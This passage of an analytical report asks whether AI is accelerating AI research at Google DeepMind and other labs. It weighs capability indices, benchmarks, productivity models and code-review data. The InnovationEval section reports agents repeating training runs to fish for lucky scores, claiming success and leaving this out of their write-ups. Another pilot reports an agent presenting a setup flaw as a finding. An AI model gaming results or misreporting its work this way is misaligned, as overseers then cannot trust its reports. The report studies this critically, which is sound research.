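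By the autumn there was more evidence, and METR judged that Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. METR's estimate was imprecise even with inside access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Todd's caution was reasonable in the spring, but an acceleration may already have been under way.

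Any speed-up may also be too small for Google's index to detect. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive in the spring. Todd estimates that this made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also requires computing power. A gain of that size would add 0.12 points to the index in six months, well within the noise. This is consistent with Google's claim, which denied only a "significant" acceleration, but the index cannot yet show whether AI has begun to speed up research at all.

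### A steady line with changing inputs

More compute and better methods both raise a model's score. If one of them contributes less than before, AI could speed up the other without changing how fast scores rise overall.

Suppose that Google's training compute quadruples every year and accounts for 0.6 points of the index's yearly gain of 1.2, while better methods account for the other 0.6. If compute only doubles the next year, its contribution falls by half, to 0.3 points, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. If the index still rises by 1.2, better methods must have contributed 0.9 points, 50% more than before. AI could have caused that entire increase, and the index would still rise in a straight line.

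The same thing can happen if good ideas become harder to find. If this year's improvements take 30% more work than last year's and AI lets researchers do 30% more, the pace of progress stays the same. Progress would have slowed without AI, but an index of finished models cannot show that.

The little public evidence on Google's compute does not suggest that its growth slowed. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting service, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in July 2026 that the pre-training of Gemini 4, which had just begun, was its most ambitious so far. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. If Google's compute was growing faster than before, a hidden contribution from AI is less likely. But we can't tell from Alphabet's description how fast compute was growing, because each new generation of models tends to need the largest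 run so far.

To separate AI's contribution from the rest, an analyst would need the training compute of every model on the line, the compute spent on experiments, the number of researchers, the money spent on data, and the dates when new AI tools came into use. Google could also train two small models with equal compute, one with its 2024 methods and the other with its 2026 methods. The difference in their scores would measure the improvement in methods alone. Repeating the test with methods from several dates in between would show whether methods had improved faster after agents became common.

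Even then, researchers would need to work out why methods had improved faster. OpenAI has met this problem in its own data. Its experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, having risen along with use of Codex, its coding agent. But OpenAI's available compute had also grown a great deal, and researchers with more compute can run more experiments with or without agents. A better test would be to give the newest agents to some randomly chosen teams a few months before the others, though a company in a close race would probably resist making the other teams wait.

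*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's evaluators saw several of the necessary kinds of data at Anthropic: figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and the performance of unreleased models. This let them conclude with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Nobody outside Google has published a similar analysis of Google DeepMind.

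Anthropic's policy sets a threshold with separate conditions for pace and cause, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from compute or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Google's finding is about pace, so it does not cover AI help that only prevents a slowdown.

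This choice is defensible for Google's purposes. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes the danger as progress at a speed that "challenges the response time of human oversight and governance". Steady progress leaves overseers as much time to respond as before, whatever keeps it steady. But the choice makes the finding weaker evidence about how much AI can do for research. If slower compute growth has hidden a contribution from AI, that contribution would start to show in the index if compute growth picked up again.

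### Delays between research and release

A released model reflects research from earlier months. Alphabet had begun pre-training for Gemini 4 by July 2026, so researchers must have settled much of Argon's design before then, with the help of older, weaker AI models. Autonomous agents submitted a growing share of pull requests between April and September, but much of that work came too late to affect Argon's pre-training. Later stages of training can include newer ideas, so the delay is shorter for improvements to those stages.

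Any help from Argon itself would appear later still. If Argon made Google's research 50% faster from October 2026, and a new method took six months to reach a released model, models released before April 2027 would show no effect. The gap above the line would reach 0.3 points in October 2027.

A constant delay moves the whole line to the right without changing its slope, so it can hide only the most recent speed-up. A growing delay is a bigger problem because it makes progress look slower than it is. If a model comes out three months later than it would have under earlier practice, it scores 0.3 points less than expected for its release date, enough to cancel the extra gain from six months of research at the 50% faster pace. Google's delays could plausibly have grown. FutureSearch mentions repeated delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, which fits the long gap between large models that Artificial Analysis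 noted.

A similar error arises if a company's best internal model moves further ahead of its best public one. The models publicly identified on Google's line (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Argon) have all been released. Google could reduce this error by dating each model from the end of its training and including unreleased models.

### The choice of scale

Whether progress looks steady depends on the scale. Researchers who measure progress by the length of the tasks models can complete could reasonably call the same progress an acceleration. Comparing the slope of the same index at two dates avoids some of this difficulty, but it works only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. That is hard to verify because researchers rarely run weak and strong models on the same tests.

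Two respected measures gave different estimates of how much AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that progress on its index became 90% faster in April, while progress on METR's time horizon benchmark became only 40% faster, in October. An analyst using either measure alone would have detected the acceleration, but their estimate of its size would have depended heavily on which one they used.

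The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks and models. Lorica reports that METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the evaluators analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure was 1.4 when they included models from other companies. That range is wide enough to make a single straight line from Google weaker evidence than it looks. Google could test its finding by repeating the fit on the coding and agent tasks most relevant to AI research, which use the skills that Todd thinks matter most for starting a feedback loop.

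Google's line also mixes models of different sizes. It starts near a flagship, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ends near the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small models usually score lower than large ones from the same period, so having more of them towards the end can make the line flatter than the underlying progress. Between the two flagships, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Argon, the score rose from about 0.5 to 3.3 in 24 months. That is nearly 0.12 points a month, about 17% faster than the line.

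This average doesn't show whether the pace changed along the way. Epoch's scores for Google's larger models are more useful here, and they rose slightly more slowly after Gemini 3 Pro than before it. But the uncertainty is large, because Epoch's range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 145 and Argon 166. At the low end, Google gained 6.5 points in the five and a half months before Gemini 3 Pro and 14.5 in the ten and a half months after it, so its pace rose from about 1.2 to 1.4 points a month. At the high end, Google gained 13.4 points and then 7.6, so its pace fell from about 2.4 to 0.7 points a month. A modest speed-up is possible within that range, but a doubling is not, unless the other two models' scores are also wrong.

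### Google's assessment of its own work

Anyone can test Google's public models, and Epoch's index already provides an independent check on their scores. If Google published all the scores and its fitting code, outsiders could also see whether the line stayed straight without certain benchmarks or without the Flash models. They would need Google's cooperation to check how much compute and staff each model took, or how good the unreleased models are. The Google report lists no external testing of its findings on AI research.

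Google has reasons both to play down a speed-up and to emphasize it. Its safety framework sets critical levels for both the acceleration and the automation of AI research, so a finding of large acceleration would bring new obligations and public scrutiny. But a company that appears to be speeding up its own research is attractive to investors and to the researchers it wants to hire. These incentives don't fully cancel out, because a company can describe its progress cautiously in a safety report and more boldly in an interview, and both descriptions can be accurate.

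Anthropic's public statements show how much a careful summary can leave out. In August 2026 the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to a factor of two. Google's phrase "no significant end-to-end acceleration" is similarly unclear unless Google says how large an increase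 it would call significant.

Outside reviewers can also find that a conclusion lacks support without showing that it is false. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. The problems included a small staff survey with coarse answer options and a failure to consider that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. The last criticism applies less to Google, which assessed acceleration separately from automation. Google also based its finding on model scores instead of its researchers' impressions.

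External reviews have limits too. For its autumn assessment, METR let Anthropic remove non-public information, and the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and describe the kinds of evidence removed. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, but METR had no need to defend Anthropic's earlier conclusions.

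Google could also publish more without giving an outside evaluator access. In November 2026, OpenAI released a second set of measurements of its own research, covering agent use relative to labour costs, how researchers spend their time, the number of experiments, and its own version of the Epoch index. In September, OpenAI had argued that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its figures are still self-reported, but publishing inputs and outputs together helps outsiders notice when one changes and the other does not.

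## Which parts of AI research can AI agents do?

AI agents write code well and can run experiments that someone else has defined. They are much weaker at designing experiments, interpreting results and judging which ideas deserve more work. This fits Google's second finding in the Argon safety report (pages 76 to 78), that AI was automating some components of AI research while people stayed involved.

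To illustrate the components of AI research, suppose a researcher wonders whether a coding model would improve if its training data included failed programs as well as working ones.

1. Choosing a question: the researcher picks this idea over dozens of others that need the same computers.
2. Designing an experiment: the plan is to train two small models that differ only in their data, and to compare them on a coding test.
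3. Writing code: a program has to collect the failed attempts and mix them into the data.
4. Running and debugging: the training run crashes overnight on a damaged file, and someone has to find and fix the problem.
5. Reading the results: the second model scores two points higher, which could be a real gain or luck.
6. Deciding what to do next: the researcher can repeat the experiment, try it on a larger model or drop the idea.

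The percentage of code that AI writes covers only the third step and part of the fourth. Even if an agent did both steps without help, the researcher would still have to make every decision in the other four.

### Writing code and getting it to run

Google tests these middle steps internally with Google RE-Bench, a set of 74 realistic engineering tasks. Argon completed about half of its 1,389 runs, according to figures credited to the Argon safety report. Gemini 3.7 Flash, an earlier and lighter model, completed 27%.

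Argon averaged about 19 attempts per task. Repetition is useful because an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time, but 19 attempts at one task are less informative than one attempt at each of 19 tasks. If every attempt had been at a different task, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If Argon always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, repeat attempts would add no information, and the margin would be about 11 points. In either case, the improvement over 27% is too large to be luck alone, although Argon's greater size may explain part of it.

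A success rate of one half could mean that Argon solves every task half the time, or that it solves half the tasks every time. In the first case, an engineer with a reliable automatic test could run the agent four times and get at least one working solution 94% of the time. In the second, repeating a failed task would not help. Argon probably falls somewhere between the two. Without an automatic test, repeated attempts are much less useful even in the first case, because the engineer has to read all four and work out which one is right. Such a success rate may help explain why autonomous agents produced only about an eighth of Google's pull requests in September.

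*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an older test with a similar name, which METR built to compare AI agents with human experts. The test has seven open-ended research engineering tasks. For each task, the person or agent gets a starting solution, a machine with one to six powerful AI chips, and a way to score progress.

Wijk and colleagues found that human experts made better use of extra time than AI agents did. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents used models that are now about two years old, so people would almost certainly need longer to catch up with today's agents.

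Scores on the two tests cannot be compared directly because METR's benchmark measures how much a solution improves on seven problems, while Google's figures are completion rates on 74 tasks. A completion rate also doesn't show how Argon compares with Google's engineers, who would presumably fail some of the tasks too. In both tests, someone has already chosen the problem, so neither measures an agent's ability to find a good one.

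### Why longer tasks fail more often

Argon's success rate on Google RE-Bench fell as the tasks became longer. One likely reason is that a long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake it never corrects. If the chance of such a mistake is e for every hour of work, the chance of finishing a task of t hours is:

P = (1 − e)^t

Suppose an agent leaves a mistake uncorrected in 10% of hours. Automatic tests that let it find and fix four out of five of those mistakes would reduce the rate to 2%.

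| Length of task | Success without tests | Success with tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 85% |
| 40 hours | 1.5% | 45% |

The tests barely matter for a one-hour task, but they make a week-long task feasible. These rates are invented, and Argon's results may not follow the formula. Long tasks may also be harder in other ways, for instance because they require choosing between several designs.

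The figure of one half will probably soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) drew on METR's evaluations of public models and concluded that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Cost may be one reason, since getting a reliable average for how long people take on a 40-hour task means paying several experts for a week each.

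### Designing experiments and reading the results

Epoch AI tested agents on its own work in October 2026. It gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model had about as much context as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account. Each model got one attempt at each task and no human help.

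*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would apply the same criteria to an employee's work, and it could safely hand over a task only if the AI scored 100%. If a report meets 13 of 20 criteria, someone still has to find and fix the seven it fails, which may be the hardest, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI saves 65% of the labour. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

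The models were best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models, and it set the limit on the length of their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues recognised that the failures came from a flaw in the setup.

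This error is harder to catch than a bug in the code. When a program crashes, it produces an error message, and an agent can keep changing the program until the message disappears. Astra's experiment ran to the end and produced meaningless numbers without any warning. To notice the problem, a researcher has to find it odd that so many answers are missing and go back to look at the runs.

The test is also stricter than everyday use. An engineer at Google can stop an agent after ten minutes and correct its plan, whereas Epoch's models had to finish each task alone. The test therefore measures whether AI can replace a worker, and a model that fails may still be a valuable assistant. Some of the tasks, such as graphic design, also have little to do with AI research.

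Epoch's selection of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. The change since February is a better guide to the direction of progress. That month, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task.

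By November, none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard for employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

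Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's capability index, but they were 17 points apart on this work. So models with similar index scores can differ greatly in the skills that research requires. Google DeepMind's own index may therefore not show how quickly Gemini models are improving at experimental design or interpretation.

### Choosing what to work on

Researchers often call the ability to recognise a promising idea "research taste". It matters at the start of a project and after each result, when someone has to decide whether to continue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this ability by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and comparing their choices with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human judges and 50% for random guessing.

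The best model's lead over guessing is small for a test of this size. The model got about 55 matches out of 92, while guessing would get 46 on average and 55 or more about one time in 25. Luck is an even more plausible explanation because this was the best of several models. In November, Sarah Wang ran the test on newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it, so there is little sign that this skill has improved along with coding.

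Informed people disagreed with the experts on nearly a quarter of the pairs, so some of the experts' labels are probably debatable or wrong. A model could also disagree with the experts and still have good judgement. Checking this would require carrying out both proposals in each pair to see which was more useful, which would be slow and expensive.

The models in Epoch's November test also preferred their own output to better work by people. A company therefore can't rely on one agent both to propose a hundred experiments and to pick the best ten, because the agent might discard several of its own excellent ideas.

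Google DeepMind also surveyed twelve of its senior staff. People at that level often help choose research questions and divide up computing power, so they know about steps that an engineering benchmark leaves out. They may know less about the daily work of writing and fixing code, which agents have changed the most.

Twelve answers are too few to give a reliable percentage. If six of the twelve people agreed with a statement, the share among all senior staff could plausibly be anywhere between 21% and 79%. Even if all twelve agreed, about a fifth of their colleagues might not. These calculations assume Google chose the twelve at random from a large group. If it picked people who worked closely on Gemini or on safety, their answers could also be skewed.

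A small survey is more useful for learning whether something happens at all. One well-documented case of an agent that chose, ran and interpreted a successful experiment alone would show that this was possible. If none of the twelve knew of such a case, one could reasonably conclude that such cases were rare, but not that they never happened. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey applies less to Google, which also had benchmark results and records of its agents' use.

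### A whole research project

Separate tests of each research step can miss problems that arise when an agent has to do them all. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of complete research projects. An agent has to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that improves a model after its main training, and the method has to beat a strong existing one. The agent must come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and analyse the results.

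Epoch compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper by human researchers. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The first two agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight AI chips for more than two weeks.

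Neither came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, apparently because Sol copied methods it already had access to. But the method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

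Both agents nevertheless reported success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Anyone who sees only that run will think the method works.

The agents' working notes show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. In both cases, a person had to check the research carefully before anyone could use it, which removes much of the saving.

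Epoch then tried newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without crediting the paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original paper's result, which shows that the models had difficulty making a known idea work as well as coming up with new ones.

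But SDPO is a hard standard to meet. Most published papers come from projects that succeeded, and many human researchers with the same budget would fail to produce an equally good method on demand. InnovationEval has also tested agents on only one paper so far. The results are good evidence that these agents could not reliably run a research project alone, but much weaker evidence that they were worse than an average researcher. Owen and Bye think that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

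### When success is easy to check

Agents have done much better on research problems that people had already defined precisely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do alignment research at Anthropic, looking for ways to make models behave as intended. In small open models, the agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

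This is an impressive result in real research, and it shows that agents can do more than routine coding. But people had already identified the ten failures and found ways to measure them, so an agent could try a method, see whether the bad behaviour became less frequent, and try again. That is much easier than noticing a kind of failure that nobody has described.

Tasks that are easy to check are also easier to train models on. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and receives a reward for the successful ones. A computer can give the reward immediately if it can check an attempt by running a program or comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not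 have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. If so, agents' ability to write research code will keep growing faster than their ability to choose research questions, at least until developers find a good way to reward choosing them well.

InnovationEval shows that a score a computer can calculate is not always enough, since its agents had numerical results to aim for and still failed. One difference is that an ordinary software test takes little computing power and usually gives the same answer every time, while a training run takes a lot and its score depends partly on luck. The agents in the alignment study worked on small models, so each attempt probably took less computing power and they could learn from more of them. A test also has to be hard to cheat, or an agent may learn to raise the score without solving the problem.

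Laboratories could use their own records to make some questions of judgement easier to check. A company that has run thousands of experiments could hide the results, ask a model to predict which experiments worked, and reward correct predictions. That might teach the model a useful kind of research taste. The model's predictions would be least reliable for ideas unlike anything the company had tried, because its records contain no results for those.

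## Why can more code leave research no faster?

Faster coding shortens only the coding part of a research project. Even if an agent writes the code in a third of the time, the researcher still has to design the experiment, wait for the training run and interpret the result. The gain for the whole project depends on how much of it was coding, and on what people do with the time they save.

### Amdahl's law

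The simplest model comes from computer engineering, where Amdahl's law gives the gain when only part of a program runs faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, including three weeks of coding. If agents make coding three times as fast, it takes one week and the project takes eight, a speed-up of 10/8, or 1.25. If coding took no time, the project would still take seven weeks, so the speed-up can't exceed 10/7, or about 1.43. Tools that cut coding from three weeks to one have already saved two of the three weeks that faster coding could save.

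The maximum speed-up is higher when coding takes up more of the project. If coding took half of the time, making it three times as fast would make the whole project 1.5 times as fast, and the project would be twice as fast if coding took no time at all. But p is the share of time spent coding, so Google's figure of 75%, which is the share of code written by AI, cannot be used as p. AI could write three quarters of the code in a laboratory whose researchers never spent more than 30% of their time coding.

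### When people change what they do

Amdahl's law applies to people who do the same work as before. In practice, people do more of whatever has become cheap.

In a note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) describes an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. If AI halves the time for a pull request, the same work takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33%, matching Amdahl's law. But the engineer still works eight hours and now writes four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so by this measure the gain is 50%.

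The value of the work increases by an amount between these two figures, provided the engineer divides the time sensibly. If value is the square root of the number of documents multiplied by the number of pull requests, it rises by 41%. The range widens as AI gets faster. In METR's more extreme example, where pull requests become five times as fast, the range is 67% to 200%, and the square-root formula gives 124%.

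The highest figure is misleading because it includes work nobody would have done by hand. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates of the time AI saves engineers, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or something different. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. One example from METR's staff was redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

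Workers themselves seem to notice that AI increases their speed more than the value of their work. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded (METR, 2026). Even the value estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know how often people overestimate such gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

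### When one kind of work can partly replace another

How much extra code helps research depends on how well it can make up for a shortage of something else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Butter and margarine have a high σ, because either can replace the other.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives a formula for a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else:

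U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

- U is the researcher's total output with AI, as a multiple of output without it.
- β is the share of time that coding took before AI.
- g is how many times faster coding has become.
- At σ = 1 the formula becomes U = g^β.

The table shows the results when coding took 30% of the time.

| σ | Coding 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
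| 0 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.46 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 2.00 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.60 | 3.70 | no limit |

The top row is Amdahl's law. When coding is three times as fast, σ makes little difference, and every value up to 1 gives a gain of 25% to 39%. σ matters much more when coding takes almost no time. Output then has an upper limit if σ is below 1, because the researcher runs out of time for everything else.

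Records of how researchers spend their time could help show which row a laboratory is in. Under the formula, if coding became three times as fast, the share of a researcher's time spent on it would fall from 30% to 12.5% at σ = 0. At σ = 2 it would rise to 56%, because coding would have become the best use of an hour.

### From lines of code to finished software

Software development offers the best field evidence on what happens to extra code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's records to find out when developers started using AI tools. They compared each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI without appearing in those records.

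The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Seventeen times as many lines of code came with only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install. The gain shrank at each successive stage. Demirer and colleagues found that an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next would explain this pattern.

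Their model is stricter than Kwa's formula because it keeps human effort at the later stages fixed:

gain = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

A is the increase in output from the stage before, and θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on it. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If θ is one half, the next stage's output rises by 26% whether the amount of code grows tenfold or without limit, because people at that stage are already working at capacity.

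The drop from 17.3 times as many lines of code to 2.8 times as many commits is weak evidence of a bottleneck, since AI may write longer code for the same change. The drop from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases is stronger evidence. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. None of this measures research directly. A laboratory can learn a lot from code it never releases, so its drop from code to results could be smaller.

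### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 before the order.

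To isolate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. They estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used it more. Across the whole company, the effect could be anywhere from 1.46 to 2.09 times, because AI may also have caused some of the improvement that all developers shared.

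The developers chose when to start, so the estimate is uncertain. Two methods that compared new users only with people who had not yet started put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

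By the end, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests, according to the company's own labels. That share is higher than Google's 75%, and it accompanied an increase in output of roughly 1.5 to 2.1 times. Conditions at the company also favoured AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones was not statistically significant. Google has a lot of old code, although researchers' experimental code is often new.

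### METR's trials of developer speed

METR measured speed more directly by randomly assigning developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), even though they thought AI had made them about 20% faster. That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much.

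METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and these were probably the tasks where it helped most. Some people refused to take part for the same reason, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

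The trials measured the time for individual tasks, so even a precise result would give only s in Amdahl's law.

### Where research could get stuck

**Computing power limits how many experiments can run.** An agent can write the code for ten experiments in the time a researcher once needed for one, but each experiment still needs chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This shows how heavily research relies on experiments, but not whether better researchers could manage with fewer.

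In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ, a measure of how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, a company that could easily replace researchers with computing power should have bought much more of it per researcher. When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. When they counted how many experiments a company could afford near the size of the best models, σ was about zero, which means that neither can replace the other. Such experiments had become more expensive despite cheaper chips because the models had grown.

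The data cannot show which version is right, because there were only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90% at OpenAI. Later work has not resolved the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks that depend on one another, but leaves the limits set by experimental computing power to future research.

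Writing code faster does not shorten the training run that follows. Suppose each round of a project takes three days of coding, a 14-day run and three days of analysis. Researchers could complete about 18 rounds a year. If coding took one day, they could complete about 20, or 11% more. They can work on other projects during a run, so the delay matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the last. AI can also shorten the runs themselves, but the gain was small in one known example. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, cut a language model's training time by 1%, which would save about seven hours in a 30-day run.

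**Human review.** At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the company closed most of the gap with automated review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

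Something similar may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. For "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

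A company can thus relieve this bottleneck by accepting more risk. Google says that a person must review every change, so a shortage of reviewers there would be more likely to cause delays or hurried approvals than unreviewed changes. Careful review used to matter a great deal for agents' work. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, and the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

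Agents are still weak at choosing experiments and interpreting results, so people have to do most of that work. More code can even add to that work. If agents run 50 experiments a week instead of 10, someone has to work out which results are real.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa used this figure to estimate how much more Anthropic's researchers achieve. If coding took half of their time before AI and σ is 1, their output has risen to 2.83 times its earlier level (8^0.5), even if AI helps only with code.

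The estimate barely changes with σ, because the amount of code people write reflects both how fast they can write it and how useful they find it. Kwa's formula links the increase in code, M, to the other quantities:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

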